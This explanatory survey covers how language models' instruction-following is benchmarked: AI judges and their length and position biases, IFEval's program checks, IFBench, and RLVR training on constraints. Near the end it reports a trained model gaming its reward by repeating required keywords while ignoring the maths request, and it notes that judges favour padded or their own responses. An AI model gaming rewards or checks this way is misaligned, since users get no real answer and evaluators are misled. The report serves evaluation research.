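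Training on Super-NaturalInstructions gave the best score on the research tasks and a poor one on the new requests. This comparison is better evidence than the earlier conflicting results from Tk-Instruct and InstructGPT, because one team ran both tests and the fine-tuned copies differ only in their training data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute the high score on the research tasks to their similarity in style and format to the training tasks.

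The ratings are weaker because the researchers were judging their own model. They hid the models' names and shuffled the responses, and the two raters agreed moderately well, with a kappa just under 0.6 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But other people can't easily run a test that needs its creators as judges.

### How the chat benchmarks work

AlpacaEval, released in May 2023, has 805 prompts from several earlier sets, including Self-Instruct's. The model under test and a fixed reference model each respond to every prompt. GPT-4 then reads the two responses in random order and picks the better one. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and two identical responses as ½, and the average over all prompts is the win rate.

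As in InstructGPT's evaluation, the win rate depends on the reference model. GPT-4 won 95.3% of the time against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the reference and the judge, and GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6%. It also replaced the judge's choice between two responses with the probability that the judge gives to each.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a new version in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the 160 responses one at a time, each out of 10, and the average is the model's score. In 2023 GPT-4 itself scored 8.99,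 GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning, scored 2.61.

Chatbot Arena has human judges and no fixed prompts. Visitors to its website type any request, read responses from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena*.

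An average of each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model m has a score ξₘ and the probability that m beats another model k is

P(m beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₖ − ξₘ)).

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter. If model A's score is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of their contests. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two.

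According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), these predictions assume that the recorded contests are an unbiased sample and that a chain of contests connects every model to every other. The formula also assumes that one score per model is enough. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this assumption on Arena's votes and reports that it fails for models that resemble each other, possibly because voters differ in how they value the qualities that related models share.

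### Did the judges agree with people?

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices on MT-Bench with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, more often than two people agreed with each other (81%), and this result led researchers to accept AI judges.

These agreement figures exclude comparisons that either judge called a tie and those in which GPT-4's choice changed when the responses swapped places. That removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, while guessing would give 33%. Agreement also depended on how close the models were in quality. In the comparisons that weren't excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better, but only about 70% of the time when the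 two were close, which is when people most need a benchmark to separate them.

AlpacaEval compared judges with the majority view of several crowdworkers on about 650 prompts. GPT-4 matched the majority 69.2% of the time, a single crowdworker 65.7%, and a rule that always picks the longer response 62.2%. The rule was much worse than GPT-4 at ranking whole models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4's, though only nine models were ranked. GPT-4 cost about $14 per thousand judgments, and the crowdworkers cost $300.

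All of these figures measure whether a judge picks the same response as people do. A person and a judge can agree perfectly even if both prefer a charming response that ignores half of the request.

### What does a preference include?

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single score. That score also reflects how well the model followed instructions. On the Hawaii question, a 7 might go to a lively post with two sentences that start with the wrong letter, or to a dull post that follows the rule throughout.

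The score also reflects things unrelated to quality, such as the order in which the judge sees the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and asked AI judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 24% of the time. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match.

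Padding was a more worrying problem. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list in front of it, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version as better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. The judges were also poor at checking correctness. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests with maths questions, but in only three when its prompt included an answer it had worked out beforehand.

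Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models.

People share some of the AI judges' preferences. When only one of two responses contained a list, AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge picked it 69% of the time and crowdworkers picked it 61%. AlpacaEval's developers noticed that both gave more weight to style than to whether the facts were right.

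These measurements are from 2023, and the models are long out of date, but the biases persist. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the same three biases in judges that can also read images. The judges preferred one position, wordier versions of the same response, and their own outputs, and wordiness affected them more than position did.

### AlpacaEval's length correction

Length is the easiest of these biases for a developer to exploit, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to remove it from the scores. They asked what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices. For a model m, the reference model b and a prompt x, the probability of a win is

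logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ],

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The θ terms stand for the overall quality of the two models. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect for that model. The function tanh levels off, so extra words matter less and less as the gap grows. The last term allows for some prompts being harder for the reference model than others.

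A program calculates the corrected win rate by deleting the length term and averaging the result over all prompts. In an invented example, the quality term is −0.5, the length term is 0.7, and the prompt makes no difference. The judge would prefer the model's response 55% of the time, since logistic(0.2) = 0.55. Without the length term, the figure is 38%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by adding a sentence to the prompts, asking for either as much detail or as few words as possible. GPT-4 Turbo was also the reference model, so its win rate without the added sentence was 50%. Each cell gives the raw win rate, then the corrected one.

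| Model | Asked to be concise | Normal prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate fell by more than half when it followed an instruction to be brief. The correction removed most of that drop and moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard. The models that fell furthest were open ones trained on human preferences, which fits the suspicion that some developers had raised their models' rankings by making them wordier.

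The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is some evidence that it made the scores more like people's votes, but Dubois and colleagues note that those votes are probably biased too. Arena has since added a similar adjustment for length and formatting. The correction also treats length as a distraction even when a user asks for a short answer, because the regression has no term for instructions about length.

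### Imitation models

In early 2023 many groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some of the resulting models seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that crowdworkers rated such imitation models highly, but that the models did no better than their base models on NLP benchmarks. Training on more imitation data made their style more like ChatGPT's, but their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, stayed the same or fell.

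The paper's explanation is that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that crowdworkers without expertise or much time often chose answers that merely sounded confident. Imitation did work on a narrow task. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in Natural Questions closed much of the gap with ChatGPT on that dataset.

Zheng and colleagues found the same split with an AI judge. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on the MMLU exam questions rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Training on far more conversations raised the MMLU score to 47.1%, but the MT-Bench score only to 6.00.

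The high ratings partly reflected a real improvement. An untuned model often repeats itself or continues the prompt, so one that answers the question is following instructions better, even if fine-tuning has added no knowledge. Neither MMLU nor Natural Questions measures this. But the ratings can't support the claim that an imitation model was nearly as good as ChatGPT. GPT-4 was also a questionable judge for this purpose, and AlpacaEval's leaderboard carries a warning that its judges may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. AlpacaEval's developers later played down this concern, after three judges from different companies ranked a few models in the same order.

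### Polish against obedience

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI judges can tell a response that follows the instruction from one that is only polished. Its benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of responses, each with one that follows the instruction and one that does not. In 94% of cases, experts agreed on which response followed the instruction, a much higher rate of agreement than in ordinary preference data.

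The researchers took 100 pairs of responses from existing datasets and edited them until one response was objectively better. They built the other 319 pairs to mislead the judge. For the largest group of these, they took an instruction and searched a dataset for a similar one that asked for something different. They then paired a weak model's response to the original instruction with a more polished response to the other one, written by a strong model or a person. Finally, they threw out the pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly.

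With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon did worse than chance on the misleading pairs. ChatGPT's low score is partly due to the filtering. The accuracies don't show how often such mistakes happen in normal use.

Part of the trouble was that the simple prompt asked for the better output without saying what made one better. When Zeng and colleagues added a few rules, including one to put honest execution of the instruction first, GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 80.8%. Having it also write its own criteria and answer beforehand raised accuracy to 82.8%. So a judge's verdict on instruction following depends a good deal on whether the prompt includes an explicit instruction to judge it.

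### One name, several rankings

By 2024 developers were using AlpacaEval, IFEval and LLMBar to test instruction following. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) checked whether such tests rank the same training method best. They compared ways of picking a small part of a large instruction dataset, such as keeping the examples with the longest responses or the ones that GPT-3.5 rated highest. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on each selection and on random ones, in more than 60 combinations of dataset, method and size.

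No method of selecting training data consistently beat random choice, and results differed between tests. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval were at best weakly correlated with accuracy on IFEval, which uses a program to check constraints. With 10,000 training examples, the correlation was close to negative. LLMBar was the only test on which training on the full dataset beat every selected subset.

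Some of the disagreement is to be expected, because LLMBar tests whether a model can judge responses, not whether it can write them. The models were also all versions of the same small model, so the differences between them were probably small and easily hidden by random variation. AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, like ROUGE-L's with human judgments, comes from comparing models of very different quality. But developers usually have to choose between similar versions of one model, and Diddee and Ippolito's results suggest that their choice may depend on which test they run.

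### How good are judges now?

LLMBar has become too easy to show which of the best judges is better. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) is a harder test with 842 instructions, some spread over several turns of conversation. Each instruction comes with a checklist of about five constraints on average, and about seven responses. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, so that they differ little in style. People marked which constraints each response met. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more.

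For each response, a judge marks which constraints on the checklist are met, and the share met gives a ranking. Wen and colleagues compare this ranking with the human one using Kendall's correlation. If there are no ties, the correlation is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The researchers also report F1 separately for met and violated constraints. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

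| Judge | Ranking (Kendall) | F1, met constraints | F1, violated constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.181 | 0.840 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.751 | 0.297 |

Without ties, 0.609 would mean that about 80% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.755 about 88%. The scores for met constraints make the judges look better than they are, because about three quarters of the constraints were met and a judge that approved everything would get an F1 of roughly 0.85 on them. The violated constraints are a better test, and even the best of the 22 judges scored lower than people on those. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

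Most judges did worse without the checklist. When they compared two responses directly, as AlpacaEval's judge does, GPT-5-mini's correlation fell from 0.519 to 0.456 and GLM-4.6's from 0.422 to 0.270. Models that developers build to score responses during training all had correlations below 0.2. Responses from stronger models were harder to judge, presumably because their mistakes are fewer and subtler.

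Accuracy also varied with the kind of constraint. Judges did best on constraints about numbers and formatting, many of which a short program could check instead. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on constraints about style or the situation a response has to suit.

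## How does IFEval check a constraint with a program?

In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues at Google released IFEval, which scores only constraints that a program can check. They wanted a test that anyone could repeat without human graders or an LLM judge.

### Building the prompts

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups. Zhou and colleagues picked types they thought were either easy to check or common in practice.

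| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "fiesta" at least twice |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Kannada |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.S." |
| Detectable format | 6 | Give exactly four bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
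| Start and end | 2 | Put the whole response in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

The length group consists of counting requests, which T0's tests had left out.

Simply adding several constraints to a request like "write an essay" could have caused two problems. Constraints picked at random can clash, as when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. And if every prompt used the same wording, a high score might show only that a model could handle that wording.

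The team appended one to three random constraints to each base prompt. They then gave a language model a few examples and had it find illogical prompts, which they removed. They had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, again with a few examples, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. This left 541 prompts, in which a given type of constraint appears with different numbers and wording.

Each prompt comes with a list of constraints to check. The sample prompt in Google's *Dataset Card for IFEval* asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Its list has a label for each of these three constraints, along with the values 3 for highlighted sections and "at least" 300 for words. The program checks the model's response against this list, so it doesn't need to interpret the prompt's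 wording.

### Strict and loose checks

For a response r and a constraint c, the strict check is

followed(r, c) = 1 if r meets c, and 0 otherwise.

Each type of constraint has its own short function, which might count words or check for commas. In Google Research (2024)'s scoring code, an empty response fails every check, so a model can't satisfy a ban on commas by writing nothing.

The strict check rejects some responses that most people would accept. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model writes those words but puts the last five in bold. Chatbots usually mark bold text with asterisks, so the email ends in two asterisks, and a program that compares the ending with the required phrase finds a mismatch.

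The loose check therefore also tries altered copies of the response. There are three possible alterations:

- deleting the asterisks
- deleting the first line, which may be an opening such as "Sure, here it is:"
- deleting the last line, which may be a closing such as "Hope it helps."

Each alteration can be on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 versions, one of them the original. If T₁(r), …, T₈(r) are these versions, then

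loosely followed(r, c) = the largest of followed(T₁(r), c), …, followed(T₈(r), c).

A constraint counts as met if at least one of the eight versions of the response meets it. The code checks each constraint separately, so two constraints can pass on different versions even if no single version meets both. A comment in the code describes the result as "an upper bound".

### Three prompts and four scores

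Zhou and colleagues report both checks at two levels. Suppose there are N prompts, prompt i has nᵢ constraints, and fᵢⱼ is 1 if the response meets the jth of them and 0 if it doesn't. Then

prompt-level accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ₁ × fᵢ₂ × … × fᵢₙᵢ)

instruction-level accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ nᵢ).

The product is 1 only if the response meets every constraint in the prompt. Here is an invented set of three prompts with six constraints:

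| Prompt | Constraint | Response | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a thank-you email | End with "P.S. I do like the cake" | Ends with those words, partly in bold | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Write a riddle about a kettle | Put it in double quotation marks | Does so | 1 | 1 |
| | Use only lowercase letters | Does so | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Describe a skating lesson | Use at most 50 words | Has 60 words, in three lines of 20 | 0 | 1 |
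| | Include the word "balance" | Has it in the second line | 1 | 1 |
| | Use no commas | Has a comma in every line | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict check, only the second prompt passes, so prompt-level accuracy is 1/3, or 33%. Three of the six constraints pass, so instruction-level accuracy is 50%. Under the loose check, the first two prompts pass (67%) and so do five of the six constraints (83%).

The loose check corrects an error on the first prompt but introduces another on the third. Deleting the first line leaves the description of the skating lesson with only 40 words, so a response that is ten words too long passes. Zhou and colleagues warn about this problem with word limits and use the loose score to complement the strict one. A person who ignored the bold type but counted every word would say that the responses met four of the six constraints.

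### The first results

The IFEval paper reports scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, the small version of Google's PaLM 2, both tested in the second half of 2023. The scores are percentages.

| Measure | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |

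Zhou and colleagues caution that the two models are not directly comparable because they differ so much in size.

The prompt-level scores are lower because one missed constraint fails the whole prompt. If GPT-4 had an 83.57% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it would pass 84% of prompts with one constraint, 70% with two and 58% with three. Its actual score of 77% lies between the first two figures, as you would expect if many of the prompts have only one constraint.

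The prompt-level score can be higher than the instruction-level score. If a model passes a prompt with one constraint and misses all three constraints in another, it scores 50% at the prompt level and 25% at the instruction level. Instruction-level accuracy gives more weight to prompts with many constraints, while prompt-level accuracy treats all prompts equally. The prompt-level score is more relevant to a user who needs a response that meets every condition.

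The loose check passed 13 more of GPT-4's 541 responses than the strict check did, and 21 more of PaLM 2 S's. The scores don't show how many of these extra passes corrected an error by the strict check and how many were like the skating lesson.

### What the program does not check

One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and requests a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. The sample response in the paper is John Gamgee, London, 1876. The program checks only the word limit, by counting the words, so it would also pass a short response that gave the wrong name, left out the year or said "I don't know."

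Some constraints are easy to meet. The same prompt has a 487-word limit, but almost any answer to a question about who built something is shorter than that. Another prompt requires a list in which the letter q appears fewer than five times. A model that ignored these constraints would still usually meet them, so some of each model's score is for things it would have done anyway.

IFEval also contains a few tasks of the kind used to test FLAN and T0. In one prompt, the model must say whether the sentiment of "It is unclear how much of this money is actually being spent on children" is positive or negative, and end its response with "Is there anything else I can help with?" IFEval's program checks only for the closing question, while rank classification would score only the choice between "positive" and "negative", so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

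Sometimes the program checks only part of what a prompt asks for. One prompt asks for a song with at least ten words in capital letters "that are adjectives or verbs", but none of the 25 constraint types involves parts of speech. Another asks for a German translation of a sentence about a friend who was "not very smart", followed by a criticism of it, and forbids the word "schlau" (clever). The program checks only that "schlau" is absent, so a refusal in English would pass.

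Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, accept that IFEval doesn't explicitly assess the tasks in its prompts. They defend this by arguing that a response must meet the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That is true, and a failed check does show that the response broke an instruction, but a response can pass and still be useless.

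### Mistakes in the test itself

Even a failed check is reliable only if the prompt and the program are sound. Dong and colleagues revised 49 of IFEval's prompts, based on their own review and complaints from other users. Most of the changes were minor, and 29 of them only added that the response should be in English, which the checks for capital and lowercase letters had assumed.

More seriously, five prompts contradicted the values given to the program. In one, the model must use the letter o at least six times, but the program passes only responses that use it fewer than six times. Six others had constraints that can't all be met, such as repeating a request that contains commas while using no commas. A model that followed the instructions exactly would generally fail these 11 prompts under the strict check, which limits its score to about 98%. The function for counting letters also handled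 only a to z, although one prompt requires the symbol "#".

The loose check can pass a response to a prompt that is impossible to satisfy, such as one that tells the model to repeat a request containing commas and also to use no commas. If the model repeats the request on its first line and writes the rest without commas, the full response meets the first constraint and the version without the first line meets the second.

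### COLLIE's grammar of constraints

In *COLLIE* (2023), Yao, Chen and colleagues had described another way to build such a test four months before IFEval. Instead of a fixed list of constraints, they used a grammar, a set of rules for combining two basic kinds. A count constraint limits how many times something occurs, and a position constraint fixes what appears at a certain place. Both can apply to characters, words, sentences or paragraphs. For example, one request is for a sentence of ten words in which the third is "soft", the seventh is "beach" and the tenth is "math". In COLLIE's notation, where ξ is the model's text and ∧ means "and", this is

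count(ξ, word, sentence) = 10 ∧ pos(ξ, word, 3) = "soft" ∧ pos(ξ, word, 7) = "beach" ∧ pos(ξ, word, 10) = "math".

Positions can also be nested, so researchers can write new and harder constraints without adding to the grammar. For example, pos(pos(ξ, paragraph, 3), sentence, −1) selects the last sentence of the third paragraph.

One program turns the formula into an English instruction, and another checks the response against the formula. To avoid impossible requests, Yao and colleagues searched Wikipedia, news articles and old books for passages that fit each pattern, and took the words and numbers for the constraints from those passages. Each constraint can therefore be met by at least one passage of natural text. IFEval relied instead on filtering and hand editing, which left in some impossible prompts.

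The dataset has 2,080 constraints built on 13 patterns. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, met 50.9% of the constraints on average. It always succeeded when asked to begin a sentence with a certain word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when asked to end with one. A model that writes from left to right has to plan ahead to end a sentence with a given word.

COLLIE's requests contain little apart from the constraints, so there is no separate question, such as one about ice rinks, for the model to answer incorrectly. Its text can still be nonsense. *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), which later used COLLIE's sentence and paragraph tasks, scored coherence separately because constraints can make a model's text less fluent.

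### How IFEval became a standard score

Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models, tested open models under identical conditions on its Open LLM Leaderboard. In June 2024 it replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks with six new ones, including IFEval, partly because models had reached the level of ordinary people on HellaSwag and MMLU. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that IFEval tests formatting "rather than the actual contents generated", which allows strict scoring. It adds that the test favours models tuned for chat or instructions over models that have only been pretrained.

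The leaderboard gave IFEval a wide audience. More than two million people had visited the leaderboard in the ten months before the change. From 2023 until Hugging Face archived it, the leaderboard evaluated over 11,000 models.

Model developers adopted the test as well. Dong and colleagues cite the reports on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, from three Chinese developers, as precedents for using prompt-level strict accuracy. The testing toolkit EvalScope also treats this score as the main one.

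The leaderboard used strict accuracy at both levels, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the test published by the UK government, averages all four scores. Averaging GPT-4's original four scores gives 81.3%, over four points above its prompt-level strict score. IFEval scores are therefore hard to compare unless reports specify which measure they use.

Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. With 541 prompts, a prompt-level score of 77% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Inspect Evals adjusts the standard error for instruction-level scores because constraints in the same prompt apply to the same response, so their results aren't independent.

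By 2025, GPT-5 had reached 95.9% on the prompts that Dong and colleagues had corrected, which leaves little room to separate the best models. Newer tests such as IFBench use different constraints, but IFEval's checks remain useful in other experiments. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), for instance, studies how files of standing instructions for coding agents grow. In its experiment, one model answers requests whose constraints it can't see, and IFEval's programs check the responses. After a failure, a second model is given only the type of error, such as a wrong number of sentences, and has to choose which instructions to add or delete.

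## Do high IFEval scores carry over to new constraints and to the rest of the answer?

By 2025, IFEval had become too easy to rank the best models. When Dong and colleagues ran 46 models on their corrected version, the top five of the 20 proprietary ones scored between 93.3% and 95.9%, a gap of only 14 prompts out of 541. Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model, reached 92.1%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models with as few as 2 billion parameters passed 80%. Researchers call this saturation, meaning the top scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

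The high scores could mean that models had become good at obeying constraints in general, or that developers had trained them on IFEval's 25 constraint types. At least one developer, Nvidia, had done so openly. Its report on Nemotron-4 340B, which Pyatkin and colleagues cite, describes making training data by attaching constraints from IFEval's list to synthetic requests.

### IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released IFBench in July 2025 to test whether models can also follow constraints they weren't trained on. The benchmark has 58 new types of constraint in seven groups.

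| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Mention at least a given number of different people's names |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | Put an emoji at the end of every sentence |
| Copy | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and don't answer it |
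| Custom | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |

Some of the constraints came from people who use language models. The researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying, and kept only those that a short program can check. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. Outside the custom group, whose prompts are complete in themselves, each prompt joins a constraint to a real request from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The team used requests that were missing from WildChat's public release, to keep them out of models' training data. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. (In a second version of the test, the constraint arrives only in a later turn of the conversation.)

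IFBench revived FLAN's method of testing models on withheld material, but it withheld types of constraint instead of types of task. Wei and colleagues tuned FLAN themselves, so they knew which tasks the tuning had left out. Pyatkin and colleagues did not control the training of GPT-4.1 or Claude. Their constraints were new to other developers' models only because they were unpublished, which was no longer true once IFBench was released.

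When IFBench was released, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on it. By late 2026, the best scores were above 80%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, which reports the company's own test runs, lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. The gap between first and second place is about one prompt out of 300, while the standard error of an 83% score is about 2.2 points. IFBench, like IFEval, is therefore starting to lose its ability to separate the top models.

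The rise has several possible causes. Newer models are better at almost everything, and many of them reason before answering, which may help with a constraint like prime word lengths. Developers have also had more than a year to train on IFBench's constraints or similar ones. Outsiders can't see the leading models' training data, so they can't tell from the scores how much each cause contributed. Experiments on smaller models, where researchers control the training, give a partial answer.

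### RLVR for constraints

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each output and assigns the reward. RLVR is usually used for maths, because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. It suits constraints just as well, since every IFEval-style test already comes with checking programs.

Pyatkin and colleagues start with an ordinary request and append up to five or six constraints, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions. The model generates 16 responses to the prompt, and programs score them. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

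For a prompt with n constraints, the reward is

reward = Σᵢ vᵢ × mᵢ × wᵢ,

where vᵢ is the result of the check on the ith constraint, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the researchers set. If a met constraint counts as 1 and the multipliers and weights are all 1, a response that meets three of its four constraints earns 3. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response answers the request.

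The team trained the models on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, which it released as IFTrain. Because this training covered every type in IFEval, IFEval can't show whether these models generalize to new constraints. The team tested that with IFBench, which it withheld from training.

The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already had instruction tuning and preference training. The last column shows a variant of the method developed in response to the problem described below.

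| Benchmark | Before | After RLVR on constraints | After RLVR with a preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 | – |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.7 | 66.4 | – |

The gain of 19 points on IFBench is good evidence that training on some constraints helps with others. The gain was uneven, though, with accuracy rising from 7% to 48% on constraints about words but only from 45% to 53% on counting.

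The lists in the paper's appendices show that some test constraints were not new. One constraint, to use a given keyword as the mth word of the nth sentence, appears identically worded in both the training list and the test list. Others are very similar. The training list has a request to include a palindrome, and the test list has one to include at least ten. In training, a model must copy the text between two character positions, and in the test it must copy the text between two word positions. FLAN had the same problem with paraphrase and entailment. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report a score without the close matches, so some of the 19 points probably come from practice on nearly the same constraints.

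### How far does practice on constraints carry?

Pyatkin and colleagues ran four further experiments to help show what the models learn. The first kept the types of constraint the same and changed the numbers. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on such separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did as well or better. So training on one range of limits does not fully teach a model to follow limits outside it.

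In the second, the team left whole categories of IFEval's constraints out of the training. Leaving out the length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Without those on letter case or format, the model still scored close to 90%. Perhaps models learn case and format from other training, while counting words needs specific practice. Before the training, Tülu scored 69% on length and 94% on format, which is consistent with this explanation.

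The third varied the number of constraints in each training prompt. IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two, yet training with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training with up to three.

The last compared RLVR with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Both methods started from the same model and used the same prompts and checking programs. RLVR scored ten points higher on IFEval (89.7% to 79.7%), but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, or about four prompts. Much of its advantage was on constraint types that IFEval shares with the training data.

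### When the constraint crowds out the request

One of the paper's training examples is a maths problem. A shop sells 20 pots of flowers a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every yuan off the price sells 25 more pots. The user asks what reduction gives the highest profit. (The answer is 19.6 yuan.) Attached to the problem are four constraints:

- use the word "interview" at least five times
- write at least 972 words
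- include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder"
- highlight at least six sections

The trained model repeated the five required words in bold and did no maths. A long enough string of them earns the full reward and would also pass IFEval's programs.

Pyatkin and colleagues call this over-optimisation, and the fall in Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3 suggests that it happened more than occasionally. They also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the constraints, and it rated the model lower after the training than before. This is weaker evidence, because a recipe that never uses a word twice will look odd to a judge who doesn't know about the rule, so following the rule will itself lower the rating somewhat. AlpacaEval's prompts have no such constraints added, so the drop there needs another explanation.

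A more extreme case is Qwen2.5-7B, which Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraints straight after pretraining. It scored 53.7% on IFBench, higher than GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but won only 1.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. They attribute its low scores elsewhere to the stages of training they skipped. Even so, the result shows that a high score for constraints implies little about the rest of the answer.

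Their remedy was to add a reward model, which scores how good a response is overall. If V is the reward from the checking programs and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0.

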